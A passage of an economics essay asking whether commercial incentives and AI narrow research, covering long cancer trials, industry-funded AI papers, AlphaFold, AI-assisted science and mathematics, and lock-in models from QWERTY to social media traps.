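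Cancer trials show the same pattern. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body and has a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent. About 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, which has a five-year survival rate of about 70 per cent. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, while fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

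Early cancers might have fewer drug trials because they offer fewer scientific openings, or because dying patients want new drugs more. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations with leukaemias and lymphomas. For these cancers, regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a blood count that predicts survival, so a trial for a less deadly kind needn't take longer than one for a deadlier kind. If science or demand explained the pattern, the less deadly blood cancers should also have had fewer trials, but they did not. Blood cancers are also unlikely to be simply easier to study, because among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, they had about as many trials as other cancers.

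That test shows that long trials discourage research, but this does not by itself establish a market failure, since anyone would prefer a cure in 3 years to one in 18. The economists therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9 per cent and the number of privately funded ones by about 13 per cent. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, almost all had public funding. At the time of the study, regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six had relied on a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

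Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. They warn that this figure doesn't measure the distortion, since even a purely public-spirited funder would do less research when results take longer. Comparing public and private trials comes closer to measuring it. Public funders also lean towards short trials, and the difference between the two groups is real but smaller than the raw counts suggest.

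The American Economic Association's summary, *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), stresses the economists' conclusion that more surrogate endpoints could be "massively beneficial". A surrogate endpoint is a proxy, like engagement. A good proxy would draw profit-seeking firms towards a neglected problem, but a bad one would lead them to sell drugs that improve blood counts without saving lives.

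### Has company money narrowed AI research?

AI has no equivalent of the cancer study, but several teams have examined what AI researchers publish. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* describes a 2020 analysis by Klinger and colleagues. They found about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million articles and measured how varied the topics were. Variety grew from the late 2000s, then stalled and began to decline in the mid-2010s as researchers concentrated on deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

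Companies took part in about a fifth of AI papers in 2020, and their research was narrower than that of universities, even after adjusting for the number of papers. They specialised in computer vision, language, and applications such as online search, social media and targeted advertising, and did less on health and on AI's effects on society. This is consistent with companies choosing profitable projects over ones with larger social benefits. But research at MIT, Stanford and other leading universities was also less varied than expected for their size. This may be because they often work with companies, though academics also have their own reasons to follow a successful method.

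The OECD essay concedes that concentrating on one method may simply have been efficient. That seems more plausible now than it did in 2020, because deep learning has since worked in so many fields. A narrow range of methods also doesn't imply a narrow range of benefits, since researchers can apply the same method to protein folding and to advertising. The stronger worry is that if deep learning had stalled, few people would have been working on the alternatives.

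More recent evidence of companies' influence is mixed. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12 per cent of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Industry-funded papers cited one another only about 2 per cent more often than other papers cited them.

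These shares are probably too low, because many papers don't name their funders and companies publish some of their most important work elsewhere. The data also stop in 2022. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) has data up to 2025 and finds that computer science papers are still growing more alike, as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI. It doesn't separate companies from universities, so it doesn't show whether commercial money is the cause.

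Companies have a clearer lead in hiring researchers and building large models. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, industry hired close to 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that companies had built all ten of the largest models in 2023. Yet this needn't make the research worse. An earlier study cited in *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers by companies and universities were more likely than others to contain new and important ideas.

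### What commercial AI gives away

Counting papers also gives a minor improvement in ad targeting the same weight as AlphaFold, a system from Alphabet's research lab DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2021 DeepMind and a European public research institute opened a free database of predictions, and a year later it covered more than 200 million proteins. Alphabet collects almost nothing from the biologists around the world who use it.

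The numbers for project Y suggest that this should not have happened. Alphabet could afford it because advertising is so profitable, and it gained prestige and attracted scientists in return. A company can also hope to earn money from later versions. DeepMind shared less as the technology's commercial value grew. When it described AlphaFold 3 in 2024, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including potential drugs, it at first withheld the code and then released it for non-commercial use only. By then, a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to develop medicines.

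AlphaFold also relied on resources that no company had paid for. DeepMind trained it on a public archive where researchers had been depositing protein structures since 1971, and a regular scientific competition had given the field a trusted way to compare predictions. Few other important problems have both a comparable supply of free data and an agreed test.

DeepMind built AlphaFold specifically to predict protein structures. A more general reply to the critics is that the models companies now build for paying customers turn out to be good at many other things. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI presented new protein designs from its general-purpose models. A new protein is still a long way from a medicine, but OpenAI makes most of its money from people who use the same models for help with writing, software and office work.

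If general-purpose AI cuts the cost of both projects from 10 to 4, X earns its maker 26, and Y earns 1 instead of losing 5. The large company still prefers X, but a small firm, a charity or a university can now take on Y without a grant, using a model that X's customers have paid for. AI funded by a narrow range of uses can therefore still develop broad abilities, so the strongest form of the third premise, that commercial AI never acquires the abilities neglected problems need, looks wrong.

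### What is still missing?

AI is not yet able to solve some problems with large social benefits. The OECD essay notes that education produces much less data than advertising does. Acemoglu and colleagues write that some combinations of people and AI make worse decisions than either would alone, and that how to design better combinations is still a research problem. A more capable model may not be enough, because part of the difficulty is how people respond to advice.

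More often, the technology exists but nobody has applied it to the problem. Food couriers in China have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, so couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform added a simple tool that converted speech to text and text to speech. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who tended to have more experience, went on to outperform the others. Smartphones had offered speech recognition since about 2011, and although it has improved a great deal since then, that probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Someone also had to notice the problem and have a reason to fix it. The platform had a reason because it earns money from completed orders. It would not have had that reason to build a tool that helped the same couriers find better jobs elsewhere.

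A customer with enough money can sometimes make the more socially valuable project as rewarding for its maker. If a public health service agreed to pay the maker of project Y 3 per cent of the 1,000 in value it created, the maker would collect 30, as much as from X, and everyone else would keep 970. Governments are well placed to do this in health care and education, the two fields where Acemoglu and colleagues see the most promise. Public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health care, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. In 2009 Congress introduced payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, and the share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that a large buyer can quickly change what an industry installs, but it doesn't show that patients were better off. It is also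 much harder to measure the value of early diagnosis than to check whether a hospital has bought software.

Cancer prevention is harder still. A general-purpose model might soon suggest a promising preventive drug at almost no cost, but the company testing it could still need an 18-year trial, which would use up most of a 20-year patent. If project Y costs 10 and 8 of that goes on a trial that AI can't shorten, halving the remaining costs only reduces the total to 9, and the maker still loses 4. Validating a surrogate endpoint, or starting the patent clock when sales begin, would help such a drug more than a better model would. AI could help find the endpoint, but a company that paid for the work would also benefit its competitors, because regulators would let them use the endpoint too.

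## Does using AI narrow the range of problems that scientists work on?

Many scientists work at universities and have no product to sell, but they need publications, citations and jobs. AI may make it easier to get these by working on some problems than on others. If so, scientists could neglect important problems even without a profit motive.

### Forty-one million papers

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

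The researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They trained it on papers from the six fields, using those published in AI journals and conferences as examples of AI research and a random sample of the rest as counterexamples. The trained model labelled 310,957 papers as AI-assisted, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Checked against a sample that experts had labelled by hand, it scored 0.875, on a scale where 1 means that it finds every AI paper and flags nothing else.

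Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also led their first project sooner, after 7.33 years instead of 8.70 (Hao and colleagues treat the last author on a paper as its leader). Teams that used AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams.

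To measure the breadth of topics, the researchers used a second language model that turns a title and abstract into 768 numbers. These act as coordinates on a map where papers about similar things lie close together. From each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, and calculated for each group

extent = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the group. The extent is therefore the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. After 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields, and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

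Hao and colleagues also looked at whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. They measured engagement as the share of pairs of these papers in which one cites the other. Ten papers make 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower when the earlier work had used AI. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topics without building on each other's results. They worry that science could get stuck on "local maxima", another name for local optima.

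### Why would AI favour some problems?

The proposed explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful. A biologist can train a model on millions of protein sequences, but someone who studies how life began has very little data to train one on. Hao and colleagues compared topics that attracted a lot of AI research with topics that attracted little. The amount of available data made a difference, while popularity, earlier impact and funding priorities made almost none.

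Some made-up numbers show how this could affect a scientist's choice of topic.

| | Topic with plenty of data | Topic with little data |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year without AI | 1 | 1 |
| Papers a year with AI | 3 | 1 |
| Value of each paper to science | 1 | 5 |

Without AI, both topics are equally good for a scientist's career. If half of scientists choose each, they contribute an average of 3 a year to science. With AI, anyone who needs publications chooses the topic with plenty of data, and everyone contributes 3 a year. Scientists publish three times as many papers as before, but their total contribution to science stays the same and nobody studies the other topic.

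If a paper on the neglected topic were worth only 3, the average contribution would rise from 2 to 3. Science can therefore gain from AI even while the range of problems it studies narrows. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower focus may speed up replication and practical solutions.

### How much does the comparison prove?

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, so their result doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. If scientists wrote their AI papers in addition to what they would have written anyway, science would still cover as wide a range of problems as before. It narrows only if AI papers replace more varied work, which is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it. Another limitation is that they measured range as the distance to one outlying paper, although a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, gave a consistent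 result.

Part of the gap may come from the method used to find AI papers. BERT picked out papers whose titles and abstracts resembled AI research, and the second model used the same text to place papers on the map. Papers that all mention neural networks will look somewhat alike even if one is about tumours and another about earthquakes. Comparing them with papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, would help show how much this matters. The method also misses scientists who use AI without mentioning it in the abstract, and their topics may be as varied as anyone's.

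The lower engagement also has a fairly harmless explanation. Papers that cited the same AI paper covered 3.46 per cent more ground than those that cited the same non-AI paper. If a heart specialist and a geologist both cite a method for classifying images, they have little reason to cite each other.

AI probably doesn't account for all of the career gains. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published an AI-assisted paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with 5 papers would have a 4 per cent chance of counting as a user, and one with 50 would have a 31 per cent chance. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

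"AI" here also mostly means older techniques. The most common included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical method from 1901. The data end in early 2025, before AI agents could carry out long research tasks, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of generative AI preliminary.

### What do other studies find?

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* followed whole fields from 2015 to 2025 using the full text of 2.5 million papers. The variety of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become more alike, especially after 2022, but this trend became much flatter when the researchers removed 105 common phrases from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions. These results count against any large narrowing of science so far.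 They are consistent with Hao and colleagues' findings, because AI papers could be less varied than others but too few to affect a whole field.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, may even have widened biologists' choice of problems. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Hill and Stein found an increase in basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. This fits the explanation based on data, since AlphaFold supplied information about proteins that had lacked it. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues linking the use of AI that predated language models to greater novelty in research.

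Evidence on newer systems is less encouraging. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five language models and five agent frameworks (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area, and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. They also resembled later human research less, but this is unlikely to reflect originality, given how close they stayed to the starting literature.

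These were ideas that no scientist had selected or improved, so they may be weak evidence of what people do with AI's help. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring directions for research, the scientists often asked the model to suggest what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Models could therefore narrow research most at the exploratory stage, if many scientists ask the same model and get similar suggestions.

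The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. In these models, scientists choose incremental projects while AI can fill only small gaps, because it makes work in familiar areas easier. Once AI can fill large gaps, they choose more adventurous projects.

### More ideas than anyone can test

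*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 scientists, conducted by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

Much of the remaining work is hard to automate. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. For someone who saved seven hours, that would be more than an hour and three-quarters.

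A longer backlog doesn't mean a narrower range of ideas, and respondents also reported more insights from other fields. But a laboratory that can test only a few of its hypotheses may choose the ones most likely to produce a publishable result, and Codreanu and colleagues report "a tilt toward safer questions". That is the scientists' own impression, and the survey may include too many heavy users of AI because it recruited through online panels. Cheaper experiments would probably widen the range of research more than another source of ideas would.

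### Mathematics

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in the experimental sciences because mathematicians rarely need laboratories and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. Companies have also chosen many of the problems AI works on.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published on 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that solving famous problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years simplifying, connecting to older work and teaching. If AI companies solve problems as a benchmark, faster than anyone can absorb the solutions, the ideas may never become part of what mathematicians know. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September, according to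 *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

Three days before the declaration, Tao (2026) raised a related worry on Mastodon, that AI could use up the fruitful problems in mathematics faster than people find new ones. He compares the situation to a country that is surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding some extremely distant digit of pi, but few problems teach mathematicians anything when they try to solve them.

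Mathematicians' open problems have since been solved much faster. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. At that rate the other 68 would be resolved in about 13 months, although they may be harder and mathematicians may add new ones.

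This count measures success at what the medallists call the proxy, so it can't show whether understanding has grown. The content of the proofs is better evidence. According to Leech and colleagues, only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much. A general proof has to cover every case, so it is more likely to contain an idea that others can use, though it can also be too long or obscure for anyone to learn from.

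Some of the ideas have already impressed specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used in his own work, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer considers about as far apart as they could be, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". OpenAI's results also span most broad areas of mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, a price at which companies and universities can afford to attempt many problems that aren't famous.

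So AI has not confined mathematics to a few topics. The more serious worry in the declaration is where new questions will come from. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him understand the subject when teachers covered it later. Students may lose this kind of education if they see no point in attempting problems that a machine can solve. The fall in junior team members that Hao and colleagues found could do similar damage in other sciences if it means fewer people get trained.

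Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but doesn't accept that understanding is the goal and problem-solving merely the means. He says the reverse is closer to the truth for some mathematicians, including himself. These priorities affect how to judge the outcome, because someone who mainly wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true is better off now. In a reply to the declaration, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians can collectively interpret a machine's proof as they would a long human one.

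*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) defends the value of OpenAI's results. Aaronson knows of no direct uses for them yet, but expects practical uses to follow if mathematicians understand the new ideas. Mathematicians would need a reason to spend time understanding them. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations of results, as mathematicians have traditionally done for proofs.

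### Careers or commerce?

Sanderson's proposal is also a reminder that mathematicians were rewarding proofs long before AI companies took an interest. The companies adopted an existing proxy, and they have their own reason to favour it, since solving a famous problem brings better publicity than writing a clear explanation. Their incentives may have made matters worse, but a non-profit laboratory that wanted to demonstrate its model's worth could have chosen the same benchmark.

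The argument that commerce is to blame is even weaker in the natural sciences. The pattern that Hao and colleagues found began with techniques that scientists could use without paying an AI company. Universities and funders that count papers give scientists a reason to choose problems where AI speeds up publication, whoever makes the software. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) argues that incentives for speed and volume make AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. It cites a survey in which the share of researchers using AI tools rose from 37 per cent in 2024 to 58 per cent in 2025, although only 22 per cent of American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. Some researchers may be using AI mainly to keep up with colleagues, much as a firm has to match its rivals.

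Commercial laboratories have produced some of the year's largest conceptual advances in mathematics, as well as the protein predictions that drew biologists towards less familiar proteins. This is hard to reconcile with the view that profit-seeking AI can only solve narrow problems. AlphaFold also suggests that scientists can make a topic suitable for AI by collecting the missing data, as biologists did for protein structures. Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. For now, a scientist who spends five years collecting data on a neglected problem may have few papers to show for it, and colleagues who can analyse the data quickly with AI may be the first to benefit.

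## Can people remain in an outcome that most of them would reject?

The critics' fourth premise is that whole societies often can't leave an outcome they regret. By contrast, a scientist who regrets following colleagues into a crowded topic can usually switch to another if they accept a few less productive years. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how common lock-in is in societies, mostly using typewriters and video recorders as examples. More recently, some have tried to measure it on social media.

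### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the standard model of lock-in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he considers two technologies that both become more useful as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half (type R) naturally prefer technology A, and half (type S) prefer B. In this made-up example, each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value.

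| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + number of A users | 8 + number of B users |
| Type S | 4 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

At first, everyone follows their own taste. But type R adopters switch to B once it is 3 users ahead, and type S adopters switch to A once it is 7 users ahead. After either switch, everyone chooses the leader, so its lead can only grow.

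Suppose the first nine adopters are R, R, S, R, R, R, R, R, R. A now has eight users and B has one. If the tenth adopter is of type S, A is worth 4 + 8 = 12 to them and B is worth 10 + 1 = 11, so they choose A against their own taste, and so does everyone who follows. If the first five adopters had been S, R, S, S, S, then B would have been 3 ahead and would have won.

Until one side wins, A's lead rises or falls by 1 with equal probability. The chance that it reaches +7 before −3 is 3/(3 + 7), or 30 per cent. In those cases, later adopters get an average of 2 less than if everyone had chosen B. Type S adopters lose 6 each, while type R adopters gain 2, so even here only half of the users would reject the outcome.

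A small subsidy can't reverse the lock-in. Once A is 1,000 users ahead, even a type S adopter would need a payment of more than 994 to choose B. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that a subsidy large enough to work could tip the whole market to B. If technologies became less attractive with each adoption, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, adopters would tend to choose whichever was behind, and the two would share the market. Arthur also notes that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

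### Keyboards and video recorders

The most famous example is the typewriter keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in QWERTY order in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned QWERTY, which gave employers a reason to keep buying them. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that this cycle had kept out a much better keyboard that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. He repeated a claim that retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

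If the QWERTY keyboard were worse than another layout, an employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the gain, whatever other offices did. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) examined typing experiments and other records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) also calls its inferiority a misconception.

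The two critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, then made a more general argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but argue that many of these effects do no harm, and that others are regrettable but nobody could have known better at the time. They see a market failure only where people failed to reach a better outcome that was feasible and that somebody knew about. They think this is rare, because anyone who knows of a better outcome can try to make money by bringing it about.

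In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice after about thirty adoptions. This would happen if each adoption added 0.1 to A's value and 0.3 to B's. Adopters who consider only their own immediate payoff all choose A, and the hundredth gets 19.9 instead of the 33.7 they would have got if everyone had chosen B. But if somebody owned B, the owner could pay the first adopter 6, the second 5.7 and so on, to match the 10 that A would offer its first user. After twenty adopters and 63 in payments, B would need no more subsidy. The next eighty adopters would together get 948 more from B than if they each got 10, and the owner could charge them for some of that. A's owner could offer subsidies too, but a hundred adopters get 1,885 in total from B and 1,495 from A, so B's owner can afford to outbid A's.

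Liebowitz and Margolis find support in the history of video recorders. In their account, Betamax and VHS were nearly identical except that the larger VHS cassette could record for longer, though many people believe that Sony's Betamax was better and lost by bad luck. Sony had the American market almost to itself for two years, but customers preferred VHS, which was outselling Betamax within months of its launch there in 1977. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no cases of participants staying with an inferior product.

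These are good reasons to doubt any particular story of lock-in, but the argument can rule out too much. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organising a joint move as a cost like any other. If nobody organises one, they can conclude that it wasn't worth the trouble, and almost any lasting outcome then counts as efficient. Their solution also needs somebody to own the better alternative. Sony's rivals could sell a longer cassette, but if people would be better off with no product at all, it is much harder for anyone to make money by offering that alternative.

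### Would students pay to be rid of TikTok?

In the summer of 2023, the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this possibility by surveying more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), they call a product a trap for people who choose to use it but would be better off if nobody did.

The students first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer would generate an offer, and a selected student would receive it only if it was higher than the amount they had asked for. Asking for more couldn't raise the payment and made them more likely to miss out on it. Next, students named the amount they would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to deactivate. Finally, they chose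 whether everyone, including themselves, should leave or stay. Those who wanted everyone to leave said how much money they would give up to make that happen.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed once others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
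| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people who didn't use these apps would pay even more to have others leave, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. The Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. Non-users can't be protecting their own enjoyment of the app, so their answers are the clearest sign that its users make others worse off. The usual measure of consumer surplus omits this harm and even counts the fear of being left out as a benefit of the product.

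The averages also suggest what kind of problem this is. The next table sets the average TikTok user's position at zero when no students use the app, and assumes that students who were asked to leave have done so.

| | Others stay on TikTok | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Student stays | −$24 | +$39 |
| Student leaves | −$79 | $0 |

A student who leaves alone is $55 worse off than if they stay, and staying itself leaves them at −$24. Staying is better in both columns, so the average student faces a social dilemma rather than a coordination failure. Even if everyone promised to quit, many would be tempted to return. Bursztyn and colleagues also suspect that giving students a way to coordinate would not be enough by itself. It could still help a minority, since the share of TikTok users who would leave without payment rose from 8 per cent to about 28 per cent once others had been asked to leave.

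The students' answers might only reflect a dislike of technology companies, or a wish that everyone would look at their phones less, so the researchers put the same questions to 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. On average, these users would have needed payment to agree to everyone losing the apps, and only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. They valued the apps less when everyone would lose them than when they alone would, so a general dislike of technology may explain part of the drop for social media. But the drop was significantly larger for Instagram.

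#### Is it really most of them?

Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay to have everyone on campus leave TikTok for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The pattern is reversed for Instagram, where 46 per cent of users would pay and 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without the platform.

The questions describe different situations. Someone who would hate to lose the app for good may still like a month's break shared with classmates. TikTok also shows many videos by strangers, which would remain available after a campus shutdown but not a worldwide one. Instagram relies more on people's existing contacts, and the students estimated that about 40 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram were not at college. Closing it everywhere would also end the worry about missing those friends' posts. These explanations are plausible, but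 the researchers didn't test them.

Asked to rank three scenarios, about a third of TikTok users preferred leaving alone to both everyone leaving and nobody leaving. This fits poorly with the idea of a trap, because they could have left alone at any time. Some may lack the self-control, since a third of the TikTok users who wished the app didn't exist mentioned addiction as a reason for still using it. Others may have given a virtuous answer because they didn't have to act on it. Fear of missing out was a more common reason than addiction, mentioned by 40 per cent of the TikTok users who wished the app didn't exist and 76 per cent of the equivalent group for Instagram.

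#### Who took part, and what they believed

The participants were not typical of users, or even of students. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users who began the survey, and 46 per cent of the Instagram users, agreed to take part in a study that might ask them to deactivate. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. Weighted by group size, that is about 47 per cent of all the Instagram users asked to take part. Women made up 72 per cent of the users in the final samples. Older adults may also care less than students about what their friends post.

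Bursztyn and colleagues never carried out a joint deactivation. They had told students that it would happen if two-thirds of students at their university signed up, and no university came close. They admit that this may approach "the boundary of deception". The Instagram group put the chance of reaching the target at 45 per cent on average, so the students seem to have taken the question fairly seriously. Those who thought the target more likely to be reached were no keener to keep the app.

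Students could give negative values in the question about everyone leaving but not in the one about leaving on their own, which may have exaggerated the difference. To check, the researchers assumed that everyone who would leave on their own for nothing valued the app at −$210. Even then, the average payment needed to leave on their own was $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, so the different scales can't explain the result.

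Students may also have expected everyone to move to an app they liked better, which is harder to rule out. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that people who lose one app mostly turn to other activities, but that evidence comes from people who left individually. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 900 young TikTok users, conducted in January 2025, days before a US ban was due to begin. The share who valued Instagram more if everyone lost TikTok than if only they did was 25 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. Some of the $24 may therefore reflect the value of meeting friends on a different app rather than a wish for less social media.

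Leonardo Bursztyn also founded and runs Nomo, a company that organises joint breaks from social media, so he has a financial interest in the idea that people want them. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect companies like Nomo, which try to profit by helping people out of a trap. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and his co-authors call it an open question whether many people will use such services.

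### How a few keen users can pull in the rest

A trap needs some people to join before anyone feels left out. Donaldson, in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, describes a model by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton of what they call "bad networks". Instigators join early because they enjoy the status and visibility. Their presence makes it costlier to stay away, which brings in people who dislike the network, and each newcomer adds to the pressure on the rest. (Donaldson quotes $59 and $28 for the TikTok experiment, figures from an earlier draft.)

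In Akerlof and his colleagues' model, as in Arthur's, a small early group can decide the outcome. But in Akerlof's, new users can make membership more attractive without improving the product, by leaving non-users worse off. A company can exploit this by withholding parts of its product from non-users. According to the Bursztyn brief, TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts. Letting everyone read them would make the apps more useful to outsiders but weaken their reason to join.

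This is also why growth in users is weak evidence of growth in welfare. Suppose that, compared with life before an app existed, being the only non-user in a group of friends leaves someone 50 units worse off, while using the app leaves them 20 units worse off through wasted time and envy. They join because it is 30 units better than holding out, and their decision is evidence only of that 30-unit gain.

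### Can a feed leave something behind?

People may also find it hard to go back because using a product has changed their habits or opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, so some participants had to change feeds and others kept the one they already used.

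| Effect in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. That comparison included about three times as many people, so the researchers would probably have detected an effect of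 the same size.

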